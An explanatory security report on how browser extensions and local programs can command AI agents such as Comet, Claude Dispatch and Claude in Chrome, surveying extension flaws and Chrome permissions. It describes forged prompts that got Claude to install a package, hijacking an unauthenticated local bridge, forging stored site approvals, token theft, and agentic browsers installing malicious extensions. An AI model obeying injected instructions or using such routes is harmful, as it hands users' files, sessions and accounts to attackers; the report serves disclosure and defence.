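SquareX says it notified Perplexity on November 4 and received no reply. After SquareX published its report, Perplexity disabled the function in an unannounced update. Perplexity later confirmed the change and attributed it to an "abundance of caution". It called the report fake but expected the publicity to prompt many people to try their own attacks. SquareX found no evidence that Perplexity itself had misused the function.

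Disabling the function blocked this route for every kind of attacker, but it also removed the local MCP feature. SquareX had also asked Perplexity to tell users about the capability and let them opt out. If Perplexity brings the feature back, the browser itself could show the user the exact command and ask before running it. A similar prompt had already stopped Hacktron from installing an extension.

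### A phone feature that also accepted the website

Anthropic launched Dispatch on March 17, 2026, according to its *Release notes*. Dispatch lets the user send a task from a phone to Claude Desktop, a program that can run commands on the computer. Claude can use the computer's files and applications, as well as connected services such as email, according to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*. Development tasks go to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and most others go to Cowork, its agent for office tasks. The computer must be awake with Claude Desktop open.

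On the same help page, Anthropic warned that instructions from the phone could lead to actions that are hard or impossible to undo, and said users should trust every app and service in the chain. Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, although the website showed no link to the feature. A user reading the warning would take the chain to mean the phone and the desktop program.

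An extension that could run a script on claude.ai could therefore send tasks to Claude Desktop as if they came from the user. These forged tasks did not need Claude in Chrome or its `externally_connectable` setting. They presumably went through Anthropic's servers, as tasks from a phone do, so Chrome's checks on messages between pages and extensions did not apply.

This was possible because Dispatch treated a valid session on the website as proof that the user had ordered the task, though any script in the page can use the same session. Accepting tasks only from the paired phone and Claude Desktop would have blocked this route without affecting the use Anthropic described on its help page.

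### The test with Calculator

In Weizman's test, a script on claude.ai sent four prompts asking Claude to install a software package. Claude did not install it at first because the package was unfamiliar, but did so after a follow-up message that also appeared to come from the user. The package opened the Calculator app, a common harmless way to prove that an attacker can run code. The researchers say the same step could have stolen files or installed a backdoor, within the limits of Claude's permissions on the computer.

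According to Anthropic's documentation, Dispatch forwards permission requests to the user and denies them if the user doesn't respond within ten minutes. The approval prompts gave no protection in the test.

Claude's hesitation shows that the model exercised some judgement, whereas Comet's MCP function allowed none. But the model was judging a conversation in which the attacker posed as the user. The script could also read Claude's replies, which was not possible in LayerX's tests of Claude in Chrome.

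The result is serious even for an extension that can already read every website, because such an extension has no general permission to start programs. It gained that ability through Dispatch.

### One account on two computers

Weizman ran the browser and Claude Desktop on the same computer. Since Dispatch is meant to connect devices, Weizman argues that an extension on one computer could also send commands to Claude Desktop on another if both use the same Claude account. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) notes that the researchers described this case but did not demonstrate it.

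This matters most for people who use a personal Claude account on a work laptop. A malicious extension in their browser at home could then run commands on the laptop. The employer may have no control over the Claude account and no way to inspect the home computer. Forever Security says its researchers have seen personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch turned on at customers' workplaces. This is evidence that the setup exists, but the company sells protection for such computers and gives no figures. It reported no real attacks.

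The untested step is plausible because a phone already sends tasks to another device this way. A test would still have been useful, since Anthropic might apply extra checks to requests from a new location or an unfamiliar browser.

### Retirement instead of a repair

Forever Security reported the flaw on May 14, 2026. Anthropic accepted it as valid five days later but closed the report as a duplicate of a problem it had found internally. On October 13, Anthropic told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Weizman wrote on November 4 that attackers could still exploit the flaw. By then, Anthropic had closed Dispatch to new users but still let existing ones use it.

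*Anthropic tue Claude Dispatch, son agent piloté depuis le smartphone* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Anthropic emailed users on November 30 to say it would shut Dispatch down in stages from December 7. *Claude Dispatch migrieren* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that each account gets its own shutdown date and seven days' notice. Dispatch works as before until that date, after which users can no longer message it or pair a new phone, and it disappears from Claude Desktop and the web.

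The first accounts will lose Dispatch almost seven months after Forever Security's report, and others will keep it longer. Anyone who no longer needs Dispatch can turn it off before the notice arrives, as the researchers recommend for cross-device use. Closing Claude Desktop also stops Dispatch from acting on the computer, but only until the user reopens the program.

Moving away from Dispatch also carries a smaller risk. On personal paid plans, Anthropic offers to copy the Dispatch conversation and Claude's stored notes into a project in the user's account. Januschewsky points out that this uploads data that was previously only on the computer, and recommends downloading it locally if the conversations contain customer or personnel data. Any extension that can read claude.ai could presumably read the copied project too.

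### Whether the replacements have the same flaw

Weizman says extensions can carry out "the very same attack" through Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions. The write-up contains no test of either, and The Hacker News reports the researchers plan a follow-up. The claim matters because Januschewsky recommends both as replacements for Dispatch, along with a new version of Claude's projects that can work with folders on the computer.

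Remote Control, the closer match, lets a user direct Claude Code from another device while the work runs on the user's own machine. GadgetBond's *Claude Code now starts from your phone* (2026) describes an August update that lets users start new sessions from their phones too. If a script on claude.ai could also start sessions, it would have access to an agent that routinely runs commands.

Since June 25, Anthropic has let administrators of Team and Enterprise plans require members to verify a device before using it to view or steer Claude Code sessions. This could stop an unverified home computer from controlling a work laptop. It would probably not stop a malicious extension in a browser that the user has verified, and an employer cannot impose the rule on an employee's personal account.

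Cowork differs more from Dispatch because users can start a session on claude.ai that runs on Anthropic's servers, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Cowork*. A command in that session would not normally run on the user's computer. According to Anthropic, Claude can still use local files, the browser and the computer itself while the desktop program is open, but it can reach only files in folders the user has connected. A forged task might therefore expose those files. Running an attacker's program on the computer would take a further step, perhaps through the feature that lets Claude operate desktop applications.

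Anthropic's descriptions support Weizman's broader point that the website can, by design, direct an agent that has access to the computer. No one has tested whether an extension could use either feature to run code, as one did with Dispatch.

### What users had agreed to

If SquareX is right, every Comet user on macOS and Windows was exposed by default, even without setting up an MCP server. An attacker still needed control of a perplexity.ai page. Dispatch exposed fewer people because it was available only on some paid plans, and the user had to turn it on and keep Claude Desktop open. The attacker also needed an extension with access to claude.ai, or some other way to run a script on that site.

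Dispatch users had agreed to more. During setup, they chose whether to give Claude access to their files, and they knew that messages from their phone would lead to actions on their computer. Separately, they had let an extension change pages on claude.ai. But they were not told in either case that the extension could run commands on the computer. Perplexity did have a consent step for local MCP servers, but SquareX's attack did not go through it.

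The two products also need different limits. Perplexity could let users register a few local servers and have Comet refuse every other command, much as native messaging does. A fixed list would work poorly for Dispatch, because people used it for tasks nobody had planned. Dispatch's safety depended more on verifying that a task came from the user's phone, and on limiting the files and commands Claude could use if that check failed.

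## Local programs that could drive the browser

Comet's MCP function and Claude Dispatch let web pages start programs on the computer. Claude in Chrome also has a connection in the opposite direction, which lets programs on the computer operate the browser. Hand (2026), in *How we hijacked a browser through Claude's Chrome extension*, showed that any program running under the user's account could use this connection. Hand works for Origin, which sells software for monitoring AI agents on company computers. Anthropic closed the report because the attack requires code that is already running on the victim's computer.

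### The bridge between Claude's desktop tools and the extension

Anthropic built the connection for its own products. In December 2025, it let Claude Code and Claude Desktop control the browser through the extension, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*. For example, a programmer can ask Claude Code to change a web application and then test it in Chrome.

Claude Code runs in its own window and cannot contact the extension directly, because native messaging only connects an extension to a program that the browser has started. Anthropic therefore put a small program, the native messaging host, between the two. The host exchanges messages with the extension and accepts connections from other programs.

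The host accepts these connections through a named pipe on Windows and a Unix domain socket on macOS. In both cases, one program creates a channel under a name, and another program on the same computer that knows the name can connect and exchange data with it. The operating system controls access to the channel much as it controls access to a file, usually by checking the user account rather than which program is connecting.

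A command passes through four stages:

1. The extension asks the browser to start the host. The browser checks that the extension's ID is on the host's list.
2. The host opens the pipe or socket and waits.
3. Claude Code connects and requests a tool, such as one that reads a page.
4. The host forwards the request to the extension, which runs the tool and sends back the result.

Nothing checks the program in the third stage, although Chrome checks the extension in the first. On the Windows computer that Hand examined, the pipe had the default Windows permissions, which gave full read and write access to the user who owned it, to administrators and to Windows itself. The pipe refused connections from other computers but accepted up to five programs at once, so a malicious one could connect without interrupting Claude Code. The macOS socket gave the user's programs the same access.

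### What a program could do through it

Hand found 15 tools behind the bridge. They could run a script in a page, take screenshots, operate the mouse and keyboard, read a page's text, fill in forms and monitor the page's network requests. By July, Island's *How AI Agents Talk to Your Browser* (2026) counted 19, including one for uploading files. Requests to the bridge were direct tool calls, so Claude had no chance to refuse them.

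The extension had one safeguard, a prompt asking the user whether Claude could act on a site. It appeared when Hand first tried to run a script on an ordinary website, and after Hand approved, the script and the other tools worked. Approval covered the whole site rather than a particular tool, so someone who had permanently allowed Claude to read a site had also allowed it to run scripts there. A hostile program could use the same approval. Island says the tools work on any site the user has open, but does not mention this prompt.

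Hand's final test program ran a script in an open tab and sent out the site's cookies, without opening a new tab or window. The severity depends on the cookies, since scripts cannot read those marked HttpOnly. A script on mail.example.com can read an unmarked cookie that covers all of example.com, but not the cookies of an unrelated site.

Many sites set HttpOnly on sign-in cookies but not on cookies for language settings or visitor statistics. Hand does not say whether the test obtained sign-in cookies or other kinds. An attacker could often copy a sign-in cookie that lacked HttpOnly to another computer and use the account from there. Even if the cookie had HttpOnly set, the script could still use the session by requesting other pages of the site. None of the tools Hand lists returns HttpOnly cookies directly, and Hand does not say whether the network tool shows the cookies sent with each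 request.

### Permissions and tokens in plain storage

The extension kept its list of approved sites in a local database that any program running as the user could read and change. Each record named a site where Claude was allowed to act but had no signature or other proof that the user had agreed, and the extension accepted whatever records it found. Hand showed that a program could make the extension treat a site as approved when the user had never approved it. The extension then ran scripts on that site without asking the user.

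The same database held two of the user's Anthropic credentials without encryption. One was an access token, which Hand describes as enough to make requests to Anthropic at the account owner's expense. The other was a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens. An attacker who loses access to the computer can no longer use the bridge but may still be able to use stolen tokens. Infostealers, which are programs that search computers for passwords and tokens, look for this kind of file.

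### What a local attacker could already take

Anthropic's decision is consistent with Chromium's threat model, which also excludes attacks by local programs. But "local code" includes programs with quite different powers, and operating systems and browsers withhold some data even from programs that run as the user.

Chrome on Windows used to encrypt cookies with a system service that would decrypt them for any program running as the same user. This protected the cookies if the disk was stolen, but not if the computer had malware on it. In July 2024, Google introduced app-bound encryption, in which a more privileged service checks that a request comes from Chrome before it helps decrypt the cookies. Malware then has to gain system privileges or insert code into Chrome, and security software is more likely to notice either. On macOS, Chrome keeps the encryption key in the Keychain, the system's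 credential store, which normally asks the user before giving the key to another program. Linux usually offers less protection because its credential stores often do not distinguish between programs in the same session.

In 2025, Google also stopped programs from using Chrome's remote-debugging interface on the user's default profile, because infostealers had started using it to steal cookies. Such changes make local theft harder, but Google does not promise to prevent it.

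| What the attacker wants | What a program running as the user can do alone | What the bridge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Usually open them, though macOS asks first for some folders | Little or nothing |
| Claude's tokens | Read them from the extension's storage | Nothing |
| HttpOnly cookies | Steal them only by getting past the browser's encryption | Use of the signed-in session without the cookie |
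| Text of signed-in pages | Read the browser window on Windows, but on macOS only with the Accessibility permission | The text on request, from sites the extension treats as approved |
| Screenshots | Take them on Windows, but on macOS only with the Screen Recording permission | Pictures of tabs, probably without that macOS permission |

The bridge therefore helps a local program most where the system's own protection is strongest. A program that cannot decrypt the cookies can have the extension use them instead, without administrator rights or a browser flaw. Anthropic reasonably rated this below an attack that any website could carry out, but it had less reason to leave the site permissions unprotected, since the user relies on them to keep Claude away from sensitive sites.

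Coding agents, like malware, might also use the bridge to drive the browser. Island's researcher used Cursor, a coding agent from another company, to work out how the bridge communicates, and had a working client in about ten minutes. A user might let such an agent run commands for a software project without intending to give it access to a bank account. Hidden text in the project could perhaps mislead the agent into reaching the account through the bridge, though neither Hand nor Island tested this. Anthropic guards against a related danger by preventing a downloaded project from turning on Claude Code's browser control through the project's own settings file, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*.

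Island nevertheless says the bridge is not a vulnerability and works as designed for consumers. It objects that companies cannot see which pages a program read through the bridge, or restrict its tools by site. Island sells a rival browser with those controls, but saying the bridge is not a vulnerability does not help it sell that browser.

### Which repairs would stop a program with the same rights

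Hand proposes that a program present a token for each session before the host accepts its commands. Anthropic had already used a token to fix another local channel. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) describes a flaw in Claude Code's extensions for VS Code and other code editors. The extensions opened a local server that did not check who was connecting. Because browsers let websites connect to such servers, a malicious website could read the user's files or run code in a programming notebook. Anthropic's June 2025 fix required a token, which Claude Code reads from a local file.

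That repair worked because a website cannot read the file. A program running as the user usually can, so a token stored the same way would not stop it from connecting to the bridge. The host would have to verify the connecting program, for example by checking its developer's code signature. Hand points out that this gets difficult when Claude runs inside another company's application, such as VS Code. On Windows, malware might also inject code into an approved program, a known limit of app-bound encryption too.

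Signed permissions would help only if the attacker could not produce the signature. Hand suggests an HMAC, a code computed from the record and a secret key. If the extension kept the key in the same database, a hostile program could read it and sign its own record. Anthropic's servers could hold the key instead, and ideally, Hand suggests, they would validate each approval. But a program that had stolen the user's tokens might still be able to request an approval in the user's name. The servers would need further proof that a person had agreed, such as a fingerprint or a password that the operating system requests.

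Hand's third proposal is to move the tokens into the operating system's credential store. The extension cannot use that store directly, so the native messaging host would probably have to access it. On macOS, the Keychain could allow only Anthropic's program to read the tokens. The Windows service that Hand names decrypts data for any program running as the same user, and the Linux stores often have the same weakness. On those systems, encryption would still protect the tokens if a backup were stolen or if malware only copied files.

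Anthropic appears to have changed the connection since Hand's study. According to its documentation, Claude Code and the extension must now be signed in to the same account and organisation, and company networks must allow access to an online bridge address. Anthropic's servers could therefore check the account at both ends. But the documentation still mentions conflicts over named pipes on Windows, and Island found in July that the local channel accepted any program without authentication. If the local channel still does, an account check on the online route does not protect it.

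### The registration that users did not request

A separate complaint in April 2026 concerned the registration files that Alexander Hanff had found in several browsers. The dates and logs in That Privacy Guy show that Claude Desktop created the file for Chrome on one Mac on December 20, 2025, two days after Anthropic announced the browser controls. It added files for six more browsers in January. Only two of the seven browsers, Chrome and Brave, were in the computer's applications folder.

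Claude Desktop's own logs recorded 31 rounds of registration. Hanff concluded that the program rewrote its registration files at every launch, so any that a user deleted would return the next time it started. Claude Code has a separate host and installs its registration file when the user first turns on browser control. Trail of Bits' *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* notes that the two hosts can conflict on computers that have both products.

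Hanff called the host spyware. Malwarebytes considers that unfair in *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026), but agrees that the registration gives attackers more to exploit. The registration file does nothing until an approved extension calls the host, so the file alone does not create Hand's open pipe for someone without the extension.

Hanff's main security argument is that an attacker who compromised one of the three approved extensions would find the connection to the computer already in place. This risk is real, though limited, because an extension cannot register the host itself. The file saves a malicious program on the computer almost no effort, because the program could create it without asking the user, as Claude Desktop did.

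The complaint is stronger as a matter of consent. Hanff argues that Anthropic broke the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which requires informed consent before a company stores information on a user's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. Registering the host in browsers that are not installed would be hard to justify as necessary, though Anthropic could say that browser control is part of Claude Desktop. The case for necessity has weakened further since August. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude now has its own browser* that Cowork does web tasks in a built-in browser by default, without the user's existing logins.

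Hanff asked Anthropic to register the host only after a user installs the extension, and only in that browser. This would remove the files from browsers that don't need them without disabling the feature for anyone who wants it. Malwarebytes requested a comment and found no public response. Days after the first article, That Privacy Guy formally demanded that Anthropic remove the files within 72 hours, and said the company had not replied to earlier messages. No public reply or legal outcome appears to have followed.

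The one report of a change comes from the Chinese security company Antiy, which wrote in *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels* (June 2026) that Anthropic had later added a prompt asking the user for authorisation. Antiy gives no date, version number or source, so it is uncertain whether Claude Desktop now asks before it registers the host.

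## How common flawed and malicious extensions are

To command a browser agent over its message channels, an attacker usually needs either a flaw that a web page can exploit or a malicious extension in the user's browser. Researchers have measured how common both are among browser extensions in general. No comparable survey of AI agents' extensions seems to exist, so the general figures have to serve as a rough guide.

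### Two scans of message handlers

Both large academic scans predate AI agents in browsers. *EmPoWeb* (Somé, 2019) searched for extensions that let a web page use their privileges. *DoubleX* (Fass, Somé and colleagues, 2021) repeated the search with a more precise tool and also counted extensions that another extension could exploit.

| | EmPoWeb | DoubleX |
|---|---|---|
| Extensions collected | May 2018 | March 2021 |
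| Extensions analysed | 78,315, of which 66,401 for Chrome | 154,484, all for Chrome |
| Flagged by the tool | 3,996 | 278 |
| Confirmed as exploitable | 197, of which 171 for Chrome | 184 |
| Share of Chrome extensions | 0.26% | 0.12% |

Somé's tool located the functions that receive messages from web pages and flagged an extension if such a function could lead to a sensitive browser feature, such as cookies, history or downloads. Somé then checked the flagged extensions by hand, working out what message each would act on and trying it on an installed copy. About 95% of the flagged Chrome extensions were false alarms. DoubleX instead traced whether data from the message actually reached the sensitive feature, or whether private data travelled back to the sender, which left far fewer extensions to check.

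Of the 197 extensions in the first scan, 63 let a page fetch data from other sites, 40 exposed the browsing history and eight exposed cookies. The most common flaw, found in 90 extensions, let a page store or retrieve data in the extension, which a site could use to track users. Some extensions had several of these flaws. DoubleX did not count the storage flaw, so its lower rate does not show that extensions had become safer. Of Somé's 171 Chrome extensions, 82 were still in Google's store in 2021, and 73 of those were still vulnerable.

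Comet's mistake of trusting a whole website was already common. About 72% of the extensions in Somé's study accepted commands only from particular sites, and Somé suspected most of their developers had allowed this access on purpose. Fass and colleagues found an extension with more than 700,000 users that would send a list of the user's most visited sites to any page on msn.com or its subdomains. An attacker with an XSS flaw on one of those pages could have obtained the same list.

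Twelve of the 184 extensions in DoubleX could be attacked through another extension rather than a web page. To test whether this attack was realistic, the researchers submitted an extension to Google's store that appeared to customise the new-tab page but also sent malicious messages to two of the flawed extensions. Google accepted it a day later. They tested it successfully on themselves and then withdrew it.

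Both scans probably undercount flawed extensions. DoubleX detected about 93% of a set of known flaws, but that set came from EmPoWeb, so a type of flaw that both tools miss would not have lowered the score. Flaws that let an attacker forge a prompt might well be of this type. The extension sends the prompt to a model on the vendor's server, and the resulting click comes back as a separate message, so the extension's code contains no continuous path that a tool could trace.

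Fass and colleagues reported 48 vulnerable extensions to the developers or to Google, but developers had fixed only five by July 2021.

There appears to have been no later scan of message handlers on this scale. In a June 2026 keynote, *On the Security and Privacy Risks of Browser Extensions*, Fass still cited the 184 extensions from 2021, although Google's store had grown to about 250,000 extensions. *An Empirical Study of JavaScript Inclusion Security Issues in Chrome Extensions* (2025) examines code that extensions load from outside servers rather than message handlers, and identifies 33 cases in which an attacker could tamper with that code.

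AI models now write extensions too. In *When AI Takes the Wheel*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave nine models descriptions of 140 extensions to build. Depending on the model, between 18% and 50% of the extensions they wrote contained a vulnerable data flow, most often exposing cookies, history or bookmarks to untrusted code. These rates cannot be applied to extensions in the store. The descriptions came from extensions already known to be vulnerable, the researchers did not test whether an attack would work, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date.

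### One flaw in a very popular extension

The share of extensions that are flawed is a poor guide to the share of people at risk, because a few extensions have most of the users. The 184 flawed extensions in DoubleX had at most 2.9 million users between them, equal to about 0.2% of the over 1.2 billion Chrome extension installs at the time.

In June 2026, a flaw in Adobe's Acrobat extension, described in Guardio's *HermeticReader*, affected roughly 329 million browsers. The extension's service worker did not check who had sent a message. Any website could load one of the extension's own pages in a frame and have it pass on a message, which then seemed to come from the extension itself. Guardio used this to copy the visible text of a user's WhatsApp Web session, including the contact list and the open conversation, after the user had visited a malicious page.

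Adobe released a fix over a weekend, and the flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-48294. Fass puts the total for all Chrome extensions at almost two billion users, counting a person once for each extension they use. Adobe's extension would account for about a sixth of that total.

Guardio's quick discovery of the flaw in the Acrobat extension matters for AI agents, even though the extension is not one. Guardio, which sells protection against bad extensions, had an AI system compare each new version with the last. The firm says it saw that the attack could reach WhatsApp less than four hours after the release. Attackers can use similar tools, so the count from 2021 probably understates what a determined search would find today.

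### Sider and MaxAI

The companies in the earlier cases have security teams and mostly answered the researchers. Many AI side panels come from smaller firms. *MaXSS & Spyder* (Weizman and Bashan, 2026) reports 10 million installs for Sider and one million for MaxAI across the Chrome and Edge stores, compared with over seven million for Claude in Chrome.

Weizman and Bashan published the article for the security firm Rebora on June 10, 2026, and Weizman later reported BragJack. They say websites could exploit both extensions to get into the user's sessions on any other site, read private data, issue commands and take over accounts. They mention the theft of local files only as a potential risk.

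The general cause is that the extension behind such a side panel puts a content script into every site the user visits. If the extension acts on a message that a page wrote or influenced, that page gains some of the extension's access to other sites. In Comet, an attacker first had to get a script onto a Perplexity subdomain, but when a content script runs on every site, any site can attempt an attack.

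Weizman and Bashan tried to contact both vendors but received no reply. They published because they considered the flaws too serious to keep from users. They also informed Google, which owns the store, and advised people to remove both extensions. The versions available on June 10 were still vulnerable, and no fix or independent test appears to have been published since.

This silence is more typical of extension developers than Perplexity's one-day patch or Adobe's weekend fix, judging by the 48 reports in 2021, of which five led to repairs. It also affects a growing market. G DATA's *Browser Spy-Ons* (2026) cites an estimate that AI-related Chrome extensions had 115 million users in March 2026.

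### Extensions that copy AI chats

Attackers have gotten many people to install malicious extensions by impersonating known AI products. Underhill's *900,000 Users Hit as Chrome Extensions Steal AI Chat Data* (2026) reports that the security firm OX Security found extensions that posed as productivity tools and copied users' conversations with chatbots. One of the two main extensions had 600,000 users and carried Google's "Featured" badge, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026). Neither is still available in the store.

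Microsoft investigated the campaign and reported in March 2026 that it had found activity in more than 20,000 companies' accounts. The extensions recorded nearly every address the user visited, including internal company sites, along with parts of conversations on ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Users could refuse the data collection at first, but later updates switched it back on.

Microsoft also observed agentic browsers downloading these extensions without the user's explicit approval, which it attributes to the extensions' convincing names and descriptions. It does not name the browsers, say how often this happened, or explain how the downloads relate to the browser's confirmation prompt, which had stopped Hacktron from installing an extension through Comet. If an agent can complete such an installation, it can install an extension that later attacks it.

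LayerX found another 30 fake AI assistants with 260,000 users in total (Underhill, *260K Users Exposed in AI Extension Scam*, 2026). The extensions loaded content from their operators' servers in a frame, and the servers controlled part of what the extensions did.

Other extensions that copied chats did not appear to be related to AI. Daily Security Review's *PromptSnatcher Extensions Stole AI Chats From 90,000 Users* describes two working ad blockers that also ran a script to intercept the traffic of eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An extension that can run its script on claude.ai has the access LayerX used to send prompts to Claude in Chrome, but the article describes these ad blockers only as copying conversations.

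Few of the reports count incidents rather than installs. The security company Expel handled several dozen cases of extensions copying AI chats within a month, according to VPNCentral's *New “prompt poaching” attack steals AI chats through malicious browser extensions*. One of Expel's examples, Urban VPN Proxy, began as a legitimate tool and started copying chats after it had gained a large user base.

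AI-themed extensions may be riskier than average. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) examined 5,551 of them and identified 154 (2.8%) as malicious that had previously escaped detection. Fass's keynote presented a study of 30,004 Chrome extensions of all kinds, in which researchers verified 68 (0.23%) as malicious. The gap is partly due to the methods, since Fass's team manually checked only about a fifth of the extensions its classifiers flagged. The two samples also come from different years.

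### Extensions that turn malicious later

A user can install a harmless extension and receive malicious code months later. The Hacker News' *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Found With Wallet-Stealing and Crypto-Draining Code* (2026) covers a campaign that the security company Socket calls Superior. Its operator created 14 of the extensions and bought the other five from their owners. In both cases, the operator waited until a clean version had enough users, then published an update that could steal cryptocurrency and passwords and insert code into selected websites.

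The purchases gave the operator immediate access to existing users. Smith, in *Superior*, reports that one purchased extension had about 70,000 users on Chrome when it received the malicious update, and a matching version for Edge had about 10,000. The campaign may have been running since February 2024, and DomainTools documented part of it in 2025.

Attackers can also take over an extension without buying it. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) cites the breach of the security company Cyberhaven, in which attackers added malicious code to extensions with 2.6 million users. It also cites a similar case that affected at least 3.2 million users. The paper's test extension attacks people who use ChatGPT for programming. It needs access to the clipboard, the ChatGPT page and the attacker's server. This is much less access than the extensions in those two cases had.

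The Hacker News' *Microsoft Removes 119 Edge Extensions That Hid Malware in Images and Fonts* (2026) describes malicious extensions that waited days after installation before stealing credentials. Removal can be slow even after someone reports an extension. Fass's team told Google about 40 malicious extensions in May 2024 and received no response. By September 2025, 17 of them were gone from the store.

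### What install counts leave out

An install shows only that an extension could have harmed someone. Smith makes this point about the 80,000 users of the bought extension, and ModHeader is a clearer example. Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, which had 1.6 million installs, after researchers found hidden code in it for collecting browsing history. According to ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* (2026), the code was switched off and there was no evidence that any data had left users' computers.

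Large totals can also combine different levels of evidence or count the same person more than once. ThaiCERT's *Over 300 Chrome Extensions Found Secretly Harvesting User Data* (2026) gives 37.4 million downloads for all of the more than 300 extensions, but the researchers saw at least 153 of them send browsing history immediately after installation. Fass's figure of 280 million users for extensions containing malware between 2020 and 2023 adds up the users of each extension, so it counts a person twice if they installed two of them.

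None of the disclosures about agents' messaging channels includes a count of real attacks. Criminals may not have needed the agents so far, since their extensions could already copy chats and steal from wallets directly. But attacks through an agent would be hard to notice, because a service's logs would show them as the user's own actions.

To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know how many browsers have both an agent and a malicious extension with access to a page the agent trusts. Extensions are common enough for a browser to have both. Guardio cites a 2025 report by LayerX, which also sells browser security, that found 99% of company employees have at least one extension and 53% have more than ten. Multiplying the share of people with an agent by the share with a malicious extension would probably underestimate how many have both, because fake AI assistants attract the same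 people who install real ones.

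## What extension permissions prevent

Chrome has several checks that help protect an AI agent from a malicious extension in the same browser. It limits which sites an extension can access, warns the user about that access at installation, and controls who can message the agent's extension. ClaudeBleed got past these checks without breaking any of them, because the attacking extension had access to a page that the agent trusted.

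### What an extension has to ask for

Chrome grants access to browser functions and to sites separately. According to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, an extension gets access to a function, such as `history` or `cookies`, by naming it in the manifest. It gets access to sites through match patterns, which can cover a single host or the whole web. Some functions need both kinds of permission. For example, an extension with the `cookies` permission can't read a site's cookies without host permission for that site, but with both, it can read even the cookies that the site hides from scripts.

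Manifest V3, the current extension format, has separate entries for these requests, according to Google's *Declare permissions*.

| Manifest entry | What the extension gets | When Chrome asks the user |
|---|---|---|
| `permissions` | Browser functions, such as history or bookmarks | At installation, if the function carries a warning |
| `host_permissions` | Use of cookies, network requests and similar functions on the listed sites | At installation |
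| `content_scripts`, with match patterns | A script of its own in every matching page | At installation |
| `optional_permissions`, `optional_host_permissions` | Further functions or sites | When the extension requests them later |
| `activeTab`, listed under `permissions` | Temporary access to the current page | Never, because the user has to start the extension on that page |

An extension with the `debugger` permission can operate any website, even one for which its manifest requests no host permission. Google advises developers to request access only to the sites they need, so that an attacker who takes over the extension can reach only those. This advice does little to limit an agent with `debugger`, so any restriction on which sites it can operate has to come from the agent's own code.

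Chrome shows as few warnings as it can for the permissions an extension requests. It leaves out permissions that Chromium considers relatively harmless and those that a broader permission already covers. For example, if an extension can read the browsing history, Chrome doesn't separately warn that it can read the list of most visited sites. If an update would add a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permissions.

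When an extension updates, Chrome compares only the permission warnings for the old and new versions. An extension that can already change every site can therefore receive entirely new code without a prompt, which helps attackers who buy popular extensions. Chrome also keeps a record of permissions the user has granted. If version 1 had a permission, version 2 dropped it and version 3 restores it, anyone who installed version 1 gets no prompt.

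The Chrome Web Store requires Manifest V3 extensions to contain all their logic, so that Google can review it. According to Chromium, the browser does not enforce this rule. The browser cannot stop an extension from including an interpreter that carries out commands from a server.

### Access that the user switches on or withholds

An extension that uses `activeTab` doesn't need a permanent list of sites. When the user starts it on a page, it can read and change that page until the user closes the tab or navigates away. Google's *Permission warning guidelines* recommends `activeTab` to developers, partly because it produces no warning. An attacking extension limited to this permission could send messages from claude.ai only after the user had started it there. That would stop many such extensions, but people who use a writing assistant inside a chatbot would routinely start it there.

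Chrome also lets the user install an extension that requests many sites and then restrict where it runs. Chromium calculates what the extension may do at any moment as an intersection of sets:

current access = active ∩ (required ∪ optional) ∩ granted at runtime

An extension's active permissions are those it currently holds, its required and optional permissions are those its manifest requests, and a further set contains those the user has allowed. If a coupon finder requires access to every site but the user restricts it to two shops, Chrome keeps its scripts off claude.ai because the user hasn't allowed that site, even though the manifest requests it.

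This is probably the most useful browser setting for someone who wants to keep both an agent and other extensions, but it requires the user to realise that a chatbot's website is as sensitive as a mailbox. Even after the user removes a suspicious extension, scripts it has already inserted keep running until the user leaves or reloads the page.

### Whether the attacking extension had "zero permissions"

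LayerX said any Chrome extension could exploit ClaudeBleed, "even one with zero declared permissions", and CyberScoop repeated that extensions needed no special permissions. This is correct in the narrow sense that the extension's `permissions` list could be empty, because a content script needs no entry there, even if it runs in the page's main world.

The extension did need a match pattern for claude.ai, which gives it access to the site. Chromium shows users the same warning for a match pattern as for a host permission, "Read and change your data on" followed by the name of the site. If an extension added claude.ai in a later update, the warning would appear then, unless an earlier warning already covered the site.

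The claim that "any extension" could have carried out the attack is therefore too broad, because the extension needed access to claude.ai. An ad blocker with access to every site could have done it without requesting new permissions, but a wallpaper extension without access to claude.ai could not. LayerX's *Invisible Threats Can Easily Turn a Chrome Extension into a Host-Level RCE* makes a similar claim about extensions "without any access permissions at all" that tamper with downloads, but that attack also relies on content scripts, which run only where the manifest's patterns allow.

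LayerX is still right that users learn little from the warning. The prompt would have named claude.ai, but the data came from Gmail, Drive and GitHub. Chrome generates its warnings from the extension's manifest, which doesn't show whether a listed site can direct an agent on other sites. In a browser without an agent, the sites named in the warning are a fair guide to the sites at risk.

### Stealth extension exfiltration

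Host permissions are supposed to define where an extension may act, and match patterns only where its content scripts run. In *Stealth Extension Exfiltration (SEE) Attacks*, Lim, Jin and Kim (2025) found that a content script could send web requests and pass on the user's data without a host permission for the site. They also report using this gap between the two kinds of site access to read local files.

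Researchers analysed 57,831 extensions from a 2021 list and estimated that the weaknesses could affect up to 351 million users. That figure measures exposure, not thefts. The first screening marked 1,770 extensions as high-risk. The researchers then ran a random sample of 50. Only 18 sent web requests during the test, and 12 of those looked potentially malicious. Some of the others needed a payment or another program to work, so the test may have missed a few.

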